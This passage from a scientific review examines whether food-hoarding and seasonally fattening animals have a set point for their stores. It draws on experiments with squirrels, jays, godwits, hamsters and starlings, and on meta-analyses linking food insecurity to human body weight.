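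If the squirrels had a target hoard size, those that lost cones should have worked harder and those that gained cones should have worked less. Instead, both groups became less active and spent more time in the nest. The squirrels that lost cones did not make up the loss, and their hoards stayed smaller than the other group's.

The same project followed squirrels that had received peanut butter over the winter. They had more old cones left than other squirrels did, presumably because they had eaten fewer, and they stored more new cones the following autumn. In twelve years of records from unmanipulated middens, more old cones also went with more new ones. *Variation in resource acquisition in a food-caching mammal* (2023), a doctoral thesis on Yukon squirrels, also lists the food already stored, but not body fat, among the factors linked to how much a squirrel caches.

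These results differ from those for hamsters, which hoard in proportion to the fat they have lost. In the equation from the previous section, a squirrel's k (its response to lost fat) may be close to zero. Its m (how much an existing hoard reduces further storing) also appears close to zero.

But the evidence is not conclusive. Squirrels with more old cones may have better territories or be better at collecting cones, which would produce the correlation in the unmanipulated middens. The peanut butter might have made squirrels healthier. The experiment during the caching season avoids these problems, but with 12 animals per group it could have missed a modest response. The disturbance may also have affected both groups. And a squirrel expecting several years without a crop might not reach its target even with the added cones, and so have no reason to slow down.

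Evidence from other animals is less direct. In one experiment, researchers repeatedly swapped the caches of paired captive birds, and males stored more after the researchers added extra caches. Collared pikas, which some biologists have called insatiable, quickly find and store plants that researchers place on their territories. This shows that pikas readily accept more food, but not what they would do with a haypile several times the usual size.

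The evidence on uncertainty is clearer for willow tits, which stored more food in a field experiment as conditions worsened. Low-ranking birds stored faster than dominant ones, but dominant birds increased their storing more. These results fit the prediction that animals store more when their food supply is less secure, but the experiment did not establish a level at which the tits would stop.

### Present appetite and future need

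If an animal stored a food only when it wanted to eat it, satiety would also limit its hoard. Researchers can test this in jays because they show *specific satiety*, which means that a jay that has eaten its fill of one food loses interest in it but may still want another.

In 1999, Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson reported that scrub-jays that had filled up on one food ate and cached less of it than of another food. Caching therefore seemed to depend on current appetite. Later experiments separated what a jay wanted when it cached from what it would want when it recovered the food.

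Sérgio Correia, Dickinson and Clayton published the first of these in 2007. They compared two groups of California scrub-jays, one of which ate the same food before caching and before recovering its caches. The other group ate one food before caching and another before recovery, so it would later want the food it had just filled up on. After experience of recovery, this second group preferred to cache that food despite having little appetite for it. In 2012, Lucy Cheke and Clayton reported a similar result in Eurasian jays, testing each bird under different conditions instead of comparing groups.

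Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future*, set out two simpler explanations for findings of this kind. A jay that finds the food it wants during recovery might remember caching it and do the same next time. This would explain why the birds changed their behaviour in the second and third caching sessions, and why scrub-jays stopped caching a food that researchers always degraded before recovery.

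Caroline Raby and colleagues gave scrub-jays only one chance to cache, so the birds could not have learned where to store food from recovering earlier caches in the experiment. Over six days, each jay spent some mornings in a compartment that always had food and the others in one that never did. On the sixth evening, the jays cached more in the compartment without breakfast. When the compartments instead provided different foods, the jays preferred to cache in each one the food it usually lacked.

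The other simple explanation is that jays spread each food evenly. They might avoid storing it where they have often found it, without imagining the next morning. Amodio and colleagues designed a test in which planning and this habit would lead to opposite results. Eurasian jays visited three compartments in rotation over nine days while the food changed on a separate two-day cycle, so each compartment had each food either once or twice. A jay that remembered the sequence could predict what would come next, and would choose differently from one that went by past frequency.

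Nine jays took part in the first experiment, and eight in a second that varied whether there was any food. In both, the jays distributed their caches about evenly across the compartments, which fitted neither explanation. The sample was small, and the rotating schedule may have been harder to learn than Raby's. The result still weakens the case for planning, but it does not establish the alternative.

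A computer model gives another reason for caution. *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* gives a simulated jay several hunger variables, which different foods reduce by different amounts. The paper reports that the model still performed well on the five experiments on specific satiety without its memory for events or its ability to learn where to cache, but its performance dropped sharply without the hunger variables.

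These experiments concern which food a jay stores and where, but not how much it stores in total. If the planning interpretation is right, a jay that is full of peanuts can still store peanuts for later. A jay with that ability might stop after 50 peanuts or continue until none were left.

### Do cachers respond to losses?

Nutcrackers appear to store fewer seeds than they could in order to keep them safer. They carry most piñon seeds to ridges at least 3 km from the trees and leave only about 10 to 20% near the harvest site. Without the flight, a trip at the end of September would take 14 minutes instead of 25, and a bird could make about 23 trips a day instead of 13. On these figures, carrying seeds to the ridges leaves a bird with more surviving seeds only if a seed buried near the trees is less than 58% as likely to survive as one buried on a ridge. Vander Wall suggests that rodents may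 steal more in the woodland, which would make the ridges safer.

Red squirrels may respond to their surroundings similarly. The University of Arizona's *Squirreling it away* describes a study on Mount Graham that found temperature and population density can affect how they hoard. More squirrels mean more competition and possibly more theft. Birds can also learn to avoid food that does not keep, as the scrub-jays did when they gave up on degraded food.

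It is harder to test whether cachers adjust the total amount they store. Canada jays and Eurasian pygmy owls offer a natural experiment, because both store perishable food and rely on cold weather to preserve it, so more of it rots in a warm autumn. Canada jays store hundreds of items a day in summer and may have only four hours a day to forage in winter. Lower survival or breeding success after a warm autumn would show only that spoilage harms the birds. Researchers would also need to know whether the birds had changed how much they stored when the same amount of food was available.

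It is also uncertain whether spoilage should make a bird store more or less. A bird that expects to lose half its food has to store twice as much to keep the same amount. In the simple formula for the best store, with q = 0.6 and c = 0.01, losing half of every store raises the best size from 7.7 to about 12.7 units. The best size starts to fall only when the share lost reaches about 95%. Birds that store more in a warm autumn could therefore be responding sensibly to spoilage. A better test of the holding cost would increase the effort of guarding or maintaining a hoard without changing the share that survives.

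### The measurement that would settle it

Researchers still need to measure how fast an animal stores food at different hoard sizes when it has plenty of food available and enough time to collect it. Red squirrels in Kluane would be good subjects because researchers can estimate the number of cones in a midden and losses there are low. Before the caching season, researchers could add or remove cones to create middens of several sizes, from nearly empty to more than a squirrel could eat in seven years. They could then keep marked cones available at a feeder and count how many each squirrel stored per day.

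If squirrels store more slowly as their hoards grow, the researchers could estimate the hoard size at which storing would stop, then raise some middens above that size to check that it does. If squirrels with enormous hoards store as fast as those with empty middens, there is no stopping level within the range tested. The researchers would have to compare squirrels on the same days to tell whether they stop because their hoards are full or because the season is ending. As in the hamster experiment proposed in the previous section, they would also have to rule out lack of room and changes in body fat as causes.

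## Whether seasonal fattening is a failure of satiety or a moving target

Some animals get fat only at certain times of year and later lose the fat even if they have plenty of food. During the fattening season, they eat much more energy than they use, which is called *hyperphagia*. One explanation is that satiety temporarily fails. Another is that the set point for fat rises, so an animal that is already fat is still below it.

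Researchers can test these explanations by making an animal thinner than others of its species in the same season and then letting it eat freely. This is much easier than changing the size of a hoard, and several laboratories have done it.

### How much hibernators and migrants fatten

Thirteen-lined ground squirrels hibernate for five to seven months and live on their fat. In *Hypothalamic hormone deficiency enables physiological anorexia in ground squirrels during hibernation*, Mohr, Dai Pra and colleagues (2024) found that captive squirrels ate 14.0 g a day at the summer peak but only 7.6 g just before hibernation. Hibernating squirrels spend most of their time in *torpor*, a state in which their body temperature falls to between 2 and 4 °C, but every two or three weeks they warm up for about a day. When offered food during these warm periods, they ate 2.4 g a day.

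By the end of the season, the squirrels weighed about half as much as at the start, so they would have to double their weight to regain their peak. Other hibernators gain less. *Conserved Noncoding Cis-Elements Associated with Hibernation Modulate Metabolic and Behavioral Adaptations* (Steinwand, Stacher Hörndli and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual gain at up to 30 to 50%. In some species, fat may make up well over half of body weight, according to the Geophysical Institute in Alaska.

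Squirrels therefore stop fattening while food is still available, which meets the stopping test. But they might stop because of the date rather than how fat they are, just as a red squirrel might stop storing cones because the season has ended.

The bar-tailed godwit is a shorebird that breeds in Alaska and spends the northern winter in New Zealand and Australia. *Extreme endurance flights by landbirds crossing the Pacific Ocean* reports that one satellite-tagged female flew 11,680 km nonstop to New Zealand in 8.1 days. In *Guts Don't Fly*, Piersma and Gill (1998) analysed nine young males that had hit a radar dome in October, probably just after taking off on this journey. The birds weighed 367 g on average, of which 201 g was fat.

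Piersma, Gill and Ruthrauff (2021), in *Physiomorphic Transformation in Extreme Endurance Migrants*, compared these departing birds with seven young godwits still feeding on the Alaskan coast in mid-September. The feeding birds weighed slightly more, at 379 g, but were only 17% fat, compared with 55% for the departing birds. If the two groups represent the same population a month apart, a godwit gains about 137 g of fat in 32 days, or 4.3 g a day, without getting heavier, because its liver, kidneys and intestine shrink as its fat increases. The samples come from different years and places, so this rate is approximate, but the comparison shows that body weight can be a very poor guide to fat.

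Piersma and Jukema found that male European godwits stopping in the Dutch Wadden Sea in May gained 5.6 g a day and females 7.5 g, about half of it fat. The birds' average weight rose steadily until the end of the month, with no sign of levelling off before they left.

The length of the flight gives a rough idea of how much fat a godwit needs. *Extreme Endurance Migration* estimates that a flying godwit uses 0.41% of its current body mass per hour. If f is the share of its weight that is fat, and it burns nothing else, its fat lasts:

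hours of flight = ln(1 / (1 − f)) / 0.0041

This gives about 45 hours of flight for a bird with 17% fat and 194 hours, or 8.1 days, for one with 55%. The estimate of 0.41% assumes a flight of about eight days, so the close match with the tagged female is not independent evidence. The calculation still shows that a store this large can be reasonable preparation for a single journey.

Too much fat would be counterproductive. Piersma and colleagues note that heavily loaded birds take off more slowly and manoeuvre less well, which puts them at greater risk from predators. Piersma and Gill point out that some Wilson's phalaropes, another shorebird, were almost as fat as the departing godwits and could not fly at all. As a godwit's digestive organs shrink, it can process less food, which also limits how long it can keep fattening.

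### A yearly clock

Many seasonal animals have a *circannual rhythm*, an internal cycle that lasts about a year and continues without seasonal cues. In 1963, Eric Pengelley and Kenneth Fisher described golden-mantled ground squirrels that lived at a constant temperature with 12 hours of light every day. The squirrels still cycled between activity and hibernation, with each cycle lasting somewhat less than a year.

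The length of the cycle rules out the possibility that the squirrels were following a seasonal cue the experimenters had overlooked. If they had been, their cycles would have lasted exactly 12 months. Instead, the cycles gradually drifted out of step with the calendar. In the wild, seasonal cues correct the drift.

A squirrel's internal clock can determine when it fattens. The clock could make the squirrel eat more in summer and less in winter, whatever its weight, or it could change the amount of fat that the squirrel's feeding controls act to maintain.

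### The refeeding test

In *Rheostasis*, Mrosovsky (1990) argued for a changing set point. Rheostasis is his term for a condition in which the body defends a level at any given moment, but that level changes over time. The main evidence comes from experiments in which researchers withheld food from hibernators at different points in their yearly cycle and then returned it.

In a study published in 1970, Mrosovsky and Fisher withheld food from ground squirrels and then returned it. The animals reached the weight normal for that point in the season, rather than their weight before the fast. This happened both in months when they normally gained weight and in months when they normally lost it. Other laboratories obtained similar results.

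An invented example shows why this result is informative. Suppose a 200 g squirrel drops to 180 g after five days without food, while squirrels that can eat freely gain 2 g a day in summer or lose 1 g a day in winter. The table shows the squirrel's expected weight two weeks after its food returns, assuming any recovery is complete by then.

| What controls eating | Summer | Winter |
|---|---|---|
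| A fixed set point | 200 g | 200 g |
| A set point that changes with the season | 238 g | 181 g |
| The season alone, whatever the squirrel's weight | 208 g | 166 g |

The experiments fit the middle row, the *sliding set point*, in which the feedback formula from the beginning of the report still applies but the set point depends on the date. Squirrels that had lost weight ended up weighing the same as the others. If the season alone controlled eating, they would have continued to gain or lose at the usual rate and stayed lighter.

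Birds give similar results. The Svalbard ptarmigan, a grouse of the high Arctic, is often about 30% fat in autumn and loses this fat over the winter, even in cages with unlimited food. When researchers withheld food for about a week in December, the birds later ate more and returned to the falling weight of birds that had not been deprived. In autumn they defended a higher weight.

Junglefowl hens lose 10 to 15% of their weight while sitting on their eggs, and they eat little even with food within reach. Hens that were deprived of food left their eggs more often after the first two or three days, presumably to look for food, and abandoned the nest if the fast went on too long. When they were fed again after six days, they ate more than usual and regained the weight expected at that stage of incubation. The hens could therefore still become hungry, but only at a lower weight than usual.

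White-crowned sparrows provide the best evidence that satiety still works during fattening. Sparrows that had gone without food before migration then gained weight faster than birds normally do at that season, until they caught up with the others. This suggests that the undisturbed birds were eating less than they could, which would not be expected if satiety had simply failed. Sparrows with damage to part of the hypothalamus also gained more than normal birds, which suggests that an undamaged brain limits weight gain during fattening.

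Some of a sparrow's rapid gain after a fast could be food in its gut or water rather than fat. This matters less in studies that followed animals until their weight matched that of undisturbed animals and then kept changing at the normal seasonal rate. Mrosovsky also reports that fat accounts for most of the seasonal weight change in adult hibernators and that weight closely tracks fat in the ptarmigan. Evidence from godwits suggests that researchers studying migrants should measure fat directly.

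### Siberian hamsters in short days

Siberian hamsters lose weight as the days shorten, even when food is always available, whereas squirrels fatten for winter. Smith, Adams and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to eating less in *Functional effects of endocannabinoid signaling on ingestive behavior in Siberian Hamsters*. A smaller hamster needs less food, so an uncertain winter can favour losing weight over storing more fat.

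Day length controls this change through a series of hormones. The pineal gland releases melatonin at night, so the release lasts longer when nights are longer. Melatonin acts on part of the pituitary gland, at the base of the brain. In long days, this part produces a hormone that acts on *tanycytes*, cells that line the fluid-filled space beside the hypothalamus. The tanycytes then convert thyroxine (T4) into T3, the more active form of thyroid hormone. In short days, the longer release of melatonin suppresses the pituitary signal, so the hypothalamus makes less T3 and breaks down more of it.

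This fall in T3 seems to be a cause of the weight loss. In 2007, Perry Barrett and colleagues reported that small implants that released T3 into the hypothalamus prevented Siberian hamsters from losing weight in short days. *The transcriptional cortical response to daily torpor in Phodopus sungorus*, a 2026 study of hamster torpor, reanalysed earlier data on the hypothalamus and found that genes involved in hormone secretion differed strongly in activity between long and short days.

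The hamsters also pass the refeeding test. In 1983, Stephan Steinlechner and colleagues restricted hamsters' food while their weight was falling. When the hamsters could eat freely again, they reached the lower weight of undisturbed hamsters instead of returning to their summer weight. This agrees with the earlier finding that Siberian hamsters do not hoard more when they are at their lowest winter weight.

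Smith and colleagues, however, found that male hamsters hoarded more in long days than in short ones, while females did the reverse. A lower winter set point would not by itself explain this sex difference. They also found that a drug that blocks one of the brain's receptors for cannabis-like substances reduced eating only in long days, so the season can change how the brain responds to a signal as well as how much fat it defends.

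### How hibernating squirrels lose their appetite

Ground squirrels have good reasons not to eat during hibernation, even when they are warm and awake. Leaving the burrow would expose them to predators when there is little food to find. Eating may also interrupt hibernation. Mrosovsky suggests that squirrels warm up partly so that their kidneys can clear waste from the blood, and eating would produce more waste. Near the end of the season, withholding food lengthens periods of torpor.

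Mohr and colleagues found that the squirrels had about the same blood level of the hunger hormone ghrelin during hibernation as in summer but responded to it much less, so a lack of ghrelin does not explain their loss of appetite. The researchers injected some squirrels with ghrelin and others with a salt solution, then measured how much the animals ate in two hours.

| State | After salt solution | After ghrelin |
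|---|---|---|
| Active season | 0.3 g | 2.3 g |
| Warm period during hibernation | 0.2 g | 0.4 g |

The change was reversible. Three squirrels that ate an average of 0.4 g after a ghrelin injection during hibernation ate 2.5 g after another injection once they were active.

In hibernating squirrels, AgRP built up inside the bodies of the cells that normally release it in response to ghrelin, which suggests that these cells were releasing less of it. The cells still had normal amounts of the ghrelin receptor, and the blood-brain barrier was intact.

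Mohr and colleagues then examined thyroid hormone, which makes the AgRP cells more excitable during a fast. The hypothalamus of hibernating squirrels contained less than half as much T3 as that of active ones, although blood levels were similar. Brain levels had already been falling during the active season, which could help explain why squirrels eat less before they start to hibernate.

Infusing T3 directly into the hypothalamus during a warm period made the squirrels eat more over the next 24 hours, though not in the first two. That delay fits a hormone that works mainly by changing gene activity. The experiment shows that low T3 is at least part of the reason the squirrels eat less. *Hypothalamic remodeling of thyroid hormone signaling during hibernation* (Chmura, Duncan and colleagues, 2022) also connects hibernation with changes in this system in arctic ground squirrels. Hamsters and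 ground squirrels therefore seem to reduce their eating through a similar change in the brain, even though hamsters lose weight before winter and ground squirrels fatten for it.

A lower set point does not fully explain the ghrelin results. In summer, ghrelin made squirrels eat when they had no obvious deficit, so it should have done the same in winter if only the set point had changed. The brain's response to hunger signals also seems to weaken in winter. But that response cannot be absent at all times, because hibernators that lose extra weight in winter regain it when food returns. Repeating the ghrelin test on squirrels well below their normal winter weight would be useful. If their appetite returned, that would show the system still detects a serious shortage.

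### What hibernators' DNA adds

In July 2025, a University of Utah team published two papers in *Science* on the genetics of hibernation. The researchers looked for DNA that had changed little in most mammals for more than 100 million years but had changed quickly in hibernators (University of Utah Health, *Hibernator “Superpowers” May Lie Hidden in Human DNA*, 2025). *Genomic convergence in hibernating mammals elucidates the genetics of metabolic regulation* (2025) combined this search with measurements of gene activity in the hypothalamus of fed, fasted and refed mice.

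The changed regions included many switches, stretches of DNA that raise or lower the activity of nearby genes. An unusually large number were near *FTO*, the part of the genome with the strongest known link to common human obesity. In the preprint of the other *Science* paper, Steinwand and colleagues deleted five of these switches from mice, one at a time. They then fed mice from four of the resulting strains normally for two days, kept them without food in a cooler cage for two days, and refed them for three.

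None of the four strains differed from normal mice in weight or body composition at the start, but each deletion had a different effect. Mice without the E1 switch used less energy during refeeding and did not fully regain their weight. Mice without E3 ate more and used more energy before the fast. Live Science's *Humans may have untapped 'superpowers' from genes related to hibernation, scientists claim* also reports that female mice without E1 gained more weight than usual on a high-fat diet.

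These results show the switches affect how mice use energy and respond to food. They don't show whether hibernators have a sliding set point, because mice don't have a yearly cycle of fattening and the tests lasted only a week. The researchers think most of the changes in hibernators disabled a switch rather than giving it a new function. They suggest that hibernators may have lost controls that keep other mammals' metabolism within a narrow range. This is speculation, and several members of the team have financial interests in companies.

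Different hibernators may also have evolved different mechanisms. In 2026, *Lack of Evidence for Gene-Level Convergence Linked to Evolutionary Shifts in Torpor* reported no single protein-coding gene with a strong link to torpor across placental mammals, although there was better evidence for shared pathways. This does not contradict the Utah results, which concern DNA outside genes, but it is a reason not to assume that bats, bears and squirrels all control their fat in the same way.

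### Leptin resistance and the set point

The main alternative to a sliding set point is that animals stop responding to leptin during the fattening season, so the system that normally limits fat stops working. There is good evidence that the response changes. In 2002, Karine Rousseau and colleagues reported that Siberian hamsters were resistant to leptin in long days, when they are fat, but responded to it in short days.

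However, resistance to leptin need not mean that control has stopped. Suppose that the satiety signal reaching the brain is s × F, where F is body fat and s is the brain's sensitivity to leptin. The animal eats more than it needs until the signal reaches a level L. Fat then stops increasing at:

F* = L / s

If leptin sensitivity, s, falls by half, the set point, F*, doubles, so partial leptin resistance could be the mechanism that moves the set point. The limit disappears only if s falls to zero, and storage would then be open-ended for as long as the resistance lasted. The successful refeeding tests during fattening are evidence against a complete loss of control, although an animal could also be using signals other than leptin.

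The set point could instead rise because L rises while sensitivity stays the same. The two mechanisms predict different speeds of recovery. If an animal's extra eating is proportional to the missing signal, then:

extra eating = k × (L − sF) = k × s × (F* − F)

With lower sensitivity, the animal eats less extra food after losing 10 g of fat, so it takes longer to recover. If only L has changed, it recovers as quickly as before.

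Rats also show a moving target, though over days instead of seasons. In an experiment Mrosovsky describes, female rats would stop hoarding at a lower weight when they were in heat than at another stage of their cycle. Hoarding increased by about the same amount for each gram lost at both stages, so the threshold had moved without much change in how strongly the rats responded to a deficit. Researchers could compare hamsters or squirrels across seasons in the same way.

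Mohr and colleagues found that hibernating squirrels had slightly higher leptin levels than active ones, but that leptin had less effect on cells in their hypothalamus. Less leptin signalling should normally increase appetite, yet these squirrels hardly ate. Their response to ghrelin was also reduced, so their feeding controls seem less responsive to signals that raise appetite as well as those that lower it. This is evidence of leptin resistance in winter, when the squirrels are losing fat, so it cannot by itself explain why they overeat in summer.

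### After a forced gain or loss

Because these refeeding tests all made animals thinner, they show that seasonal animals correct a loss of fat, but not whether they would correct a gain. The results also fit a version of Speakman's dual intervention point model in which only the lower limit rises and falls with the season. A squirrel would then have to reach a certain weight by autumn, but its body might do little to stop it from gaining more.

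The two explanations make different predictions about what happens when researchers change a squirrel's weight at its autumn peak. The table compares such a squirrel with undisturbed squirrels on the same dates.

| Explanation | After a forced loss | After a forced gain |
|---|---|---|
| A seasonal set point | Eats more until it matches the others | Eats less until it matches the others |
| Satiety is suspended and the season alone controls eating | Stays thinner by about the same amount | Stays fatter by about the same amount |
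| Only a lower limit changes with the season | Eats more until it reaches the limit | Keeps the extra fat until it uses it in hibernation |

The comparison with undisturbed squirrels is essential because every squirrel is about to lose weight, so a fattened squirrel that became thinner might only be following the normal cycle. Researchers would need to measure fat with body scans to see whether the difference between the groups shrank, and to start early enough to see a change in eating before hibernation. They could fatten the squirrels by tube-feeding them ordinary food, since a richer diet might itself change appetite.

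Researchers should also record when each squirrel begins to hibernate. If fattened squirrels started early, the feeding season would end partly because they had reached a certain level of fat, not only because of their internal clock.

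## Whether food insecurity makes animals and people fatter

A ground squirrel's set point for fat rises and falls on a fairly regular yearly schedule. Under the insurance hypothesis, the set point should also rise when an animal is more likely to look for food and find none. If two animals eat the same amount, the one that cannot rely on its next meal should be fatter. Experiments on birds and rodents mostly support this prediction. The evidence on people comes almost entirely from surveys, and it supports the prediction only for some groups.

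### Experiments on birds

In 1990, Ekman and Hake gave captive greenfinches either unlimited food or the same total amount at unpredictable times of day. Nettle and colleagues report that 10 of the 11 birds gained significant weight on the unpredictable schedule, and that the lightest and leanest responded most. Because both schedules provided the same total amount of food, the experiment helps separate the effect of uncertainty from that of scarcity.

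In 1995, Witter, Swaddle and Cuthill took food away from captive starlings for unpredictable periods each day. These birds gained weight, while starlings with unlimited food did not. Witter and Swaddle later found the same in young starlings, and again the lightest birds gained most. This could be because uncertainty raised every bird's set point to a similar level, so lighter birds had to gain more to reach it.

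Social rank also affects how reliably a bird can feed, because dominant birds drive others away from food. Ekman and Lilliendahl found in 1993 that low-ranking willow tits carried more fat than dominant ones, but lost weight when the researchers removed the dominant birds. Witter and Swaddle found the same in starlings. If the low-ranking birds simply fattened whenever they could, they should have gained weight, because removing their competitors left them more food.

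*Food insecurity as a cause of adiposity*, a 2023 review by Melissa Bateson and Gillian Pepper, lists similar gains in great tits, tufted titmice and black-capped chickadees. But experiments on zebra finches and hooded crows found no such effect. The table shows how much the methods and results vary.

| Animal | How researchers made food unreliable | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greenfinch | Same total food at unpredictable times | 10 of 11 birds gained weight |
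| Starling, 19 weeks | No food for a random 5 hours on five days a week | About 2.7% heavier relative to controls in week 19 |
| Starling, 1–2 weeks | Random gaps of minutes to hours, or food after only some pecks | About 3% heavier at dusk |
| Starling | 29% less feeding time, unpredictably | Gained weight |
| Starling | 40% less feeding time, unpredictably | Lost weight |
| Zebra finch | Interrupted feeding | No gain |
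| Rat, 12 weeks | Number and size of meals varied, same total energy | Gained more than controls once food was unlimited |

The starlings' weight loss doesn't necessarily contradict the hypothesis, because a bird can have a higher set point and still be unable to eat enough to reach it. This makes the effect of uncertainty hard to test, since the treatments that make food most uncertain also tend to make it scarce. Researchers can get around this by giving the animals unlimited food again and seeing where their weight settles, as in the refeeding tests on hibernators.

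The rat experiment was similar. For 12 weeks, some female rats received an unpredictable number of meals of varying size, while others received regular meals with the same total energy. Both groups ate slightly less than they would have chosen, and the rats on unpredictable meals gained no extra weight. When all the rats could eat freely, those that had been fed unpredictably gained more. They also lost weight more slowly during a day without food, which suggests that they used less energy at rest. The earlier scarcity may therefore have hidden a rise in the set point, although the rats may also have learned to eat large meals whenever they could. In a related experiment, a diet high in fat and sugar increased the effect of unpredictable meals.

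The gains in starlings are small, and they seem to level off. Starlings in the shorter experiments became about 3% heavier at dusk within one or two weeks, while those in the 19-week experiment were about 2.7% heavier relative to controls at the end. The methods differed, so the comparison is rough, but if starlings kept fattening for as long as their food was uncertain, they should have gained much more in 19 weeks. Bateson and Pepper warn that these birds are not a model of human obesity.

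### Uncertainty or just interruption?

Most of these experiments compare unpredictable food with food that is always available, so the birds might be responding to the gaps between meals rather than to not knowing when the gaps will come. Three experiments on starlings were designed to separate these two explanations.

In the first, some birds lost access to food for the second half of every hour, while others had a 50% chance of losing it in each half hour. The second group gained more weight, but longer gaps without food could explain the difference. On the random schedule, half-hours without food could follow one another, so the gaps would have lasted an hour on average, twice as long as on the regular schedule.

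The other two experiments kept the length of the gap constant. Starlings gained as much weight when they lost food for the same four hours every day as when the four hours came at random times. A signal before a five-hour gap made no difference either. Bateson and Pepper suggest that the birds may never have learned the schedule, or that they never evolved a way to distinguish regular gaps from irregular ones because gaps in the wild were usually unpredictable. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that interrupted food raises weight than that uncertainty itself does.

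### How the birds gain weight

In *Food insecurity increases energetic efficiency, not food consumption*, Bateson, Andrews and colleagues (2021) tested whether food insecurity makes starlings gain weight by eating more. They ran four experiments on birds living in small groups in indoor aviaries. Each feeding station had a perch that weighed the bird and read a microchip on its leg ring. In three of the experiments, the researchers gave the birds unlimited food for a week, then withheld it for 12 out of 20 randomly chosen 20-minute periods each day. In the fourth, a bird had to peck a lit key to get 10 seconds of access to food, and the researchers reduced the chance that a peck would work from 100% to 40% and then 20%.

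Across the four experiments, the starlings weighed about 1.5 g more at dusk when food was insecure but ate about 13% less. In the fourth experiment, they pecked more often and ate faster during each 10 seconds, though not enough to make up for the failed pecks. The researchers divided each bird's weight at dawn by the food eaten per bird the day before and called the result *energetic efficiency*, which increased by about 18%.

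The evidence that these starlings got fatter is weaker than the dusk figure suggests. A bird's weight at dusk includes the food in its gut, so its weight at dawn is a better guide to its fat. Dawn weight rose by only 0.5 g, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.1 g to a gain of 1.2 g, so the true change could be zero. Most of the increase in efficiency follows from the fall in eating, because if a bird eats 13% less and its weight does not change, the ratio of its weight to the food it eats rises by 15%.

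The starlings still maintained their weight on less food, so they must have absorbed more energy from it or used less. Their droppings contained about 1% less energy per gram, too little to explain this. The birds spent more time roosting in one experiment, but less in one aviary of another experiment. Bateson and colleagues suggest that metabolic rate may have fallen too, but they did not measure it.

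In the 19-week experiment, birds with unpredictable food put on fat while eating slightly less than the others. They also regrew feathers more slowly, and their telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes, shortened faster. They may have saved energy by doing less to repair their bodies. In a separate experiment, chickadees with unpredictable food gained fat while parts of their immune response weakened. If birds gain extra fat this way, it brings poorer health as well as danger from predators, which gives them another reason to limit how much they store.

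Each of the four experiments used only six birds, and the same six males took part in three of them. Bateson and colleagues also acknowledge that they had not predicted the increase in efficiency, so it needs independent confirmation. In the first three experiments, the starlings could still eat freely for about five hours a day, which the researchers considered enough time to eat as much as before. The birds nevertheless ate less, which bears on the stopping test because they stopped while food was still available.

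### Surveys of people

In 1995, William Dietz described an obese girl whose family lived on welfare and often ran short of money for food just before the next payment. He suggested that she may have become obese because the family ate fattier food to avoid hunger, or because her body adapted to irregular shortages by storing fat.

Abundant food alone cannot explain who becomes obese in rich countries. Nettle and colleagues point out that 34.9% of women in the United States were obese in 2014, compared with 17.3% in Switzerland and 3.0% in Japan, although most people in all three countries can get plenty of energy-rich food. Within rich countries, obesity is more common among poorer people, especially women. These differences are consistent with the insurance hypothesis but could have many other causes, so researchers have looked for a more direct link with food insecurity.

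Researchers measure food insecurity with questionnaires, usually about the previous 12 months. Some questions ask whether a household's food ran out before it had money to buy more, and others ask whether people worried that this would happen. Nettle and colleagues treat the score as a person's running estimate of the chance of finding food, which is p in their model. But a high score can also mean that someone has less food on average, so the questionnaires do not separate uncertainty from scarcity. The greenfinch experiment helped to separate them by keeping the total amount of food equal.

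Nettle and colleagues searched for studies up to 2015 that compared food insecurity with body weight. Of 173 candidate papers, 125 had usable data, and these reported 301 associations. The researchers combined them using *odds ratios*. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who have it divided by the number who don't. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, so a ratio of 1 means no association. The table gives the main results, some of which I have converted from the logarithms in their paper.

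| Group | Odds ratio for high body weight | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.21 | 1.14–1.29 |
| Women, high-income countries | 1.52 | 1.34–1.73 |
| Men, high-income countries | 1.03 | 0.95–1.11 |
| Children, high-income countries | 1.11 | 1.01–1.24 |
| Everyone, after correction for publication bias | 1.13 | 1.07–1.19 |

In low- and middle-income countries, the average association was close to zero. The association is therefore largely confined to women in high-income countries, and is at most weak in children there.

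In a hypothetical country where 35% of food-secure women are obese, the odds ratio of 1.52 for women would mean that about 45% of food-insecure women are obese. If 15% of all women there were food-insecure, about 36.5% of all women would be obese. Ending food insecurity would then lower the rate by only about 1.5 percentage points, even if food insecurity caused the whole difference between the two groups. Food insecurity could therefore greatly increase obesity among the women it affects but still explain little of a country's obesity.

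Nettle and colleagues note that the association in women is larger than that for an obesity risk allele of *FTO*. They also found a stronger association with obesity than with overweight. But severe food insecurity did not have a clearly stronger association than mild food insecurity, although under the hypothesis greater uncertainty should lead to more fat. They suggest this may be because the line between mild and severe differed between studies.

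### Are the published results biased?

Journals may be more likely to publish studies that find an association than studies that find none, which would make the combined estimate too high. Nettle and colleagues checked for this in two ways.

First, Nettle and colleagues compared their results with two large national surveys in the United States. For women, the log odds ratio was 0.27 in one survey and 0.42 in the combined studies from high-income countries. The combined estimate is more than 50% larger, which is the direction publication bias would produce, although the confidence intervals overlap and Nettle and colleagues describe the two estimates as broadly in line. For children, the other survey and the combined studies gave similar results.

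Second, they tested whether the results were lopsided, as they would be if small studies with null or negative results were missing. The test suggested some bias. A method called *trim and fill*, which estimates the missing results and adds them, reduced the overall logarithm from 0.19 to 0.12. The association and the differences between women, men and children remained. Publication bias is unlikely to explain the whole result, but the true association is probably smaller than the unadjusted estimate.

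### Poverty and reverse causation

Poverty can make people food-insecure and may also make them gain weight for unrelated reasons, so it could explain the association between food insecurity and higher body weight. Nettle and colleagues argue that if poverty were the explanation, the association should be much weaker in studies that adjusted for income and similar factors, but the adjusted estimates were only slightly weaker.

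Boden and McLeod, in *Epidemiological foundations for the Insurance Hypothesis*, argue that the same result may instead show that the studies did not adjust well enough. A household's annual income, for example, is a poor measure of its debts or of how often it runs out of money, so adjusting for income would leave much of the effect of poverty in place.

Nettle and colleagues also argue that measurement error has probably made the association look weaker than it is. If only half the variation in each measure reflected real differences between people, the true correlation would be twice the observed one. Their argument is reasonable, but researchers also measure poverty imperfectly, which makes it harder to separate its effect from that of food insecurity. Measurement error could therefore be hiding a strong effect of food insecurity or making a weak one look stronger.

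Obesity could also cause food insecurity. Boden and McLeod suggest that obese people may perceive their food supply as less secure. Heavier people also need more energy, so the same groceries may run out sooner.

### What happens when food security changes

One way to reduce these problems is to follow the same people over time. Suppose that a person's weight W depends on fixed characteristics a, food insecurity I and other causes X that can change:

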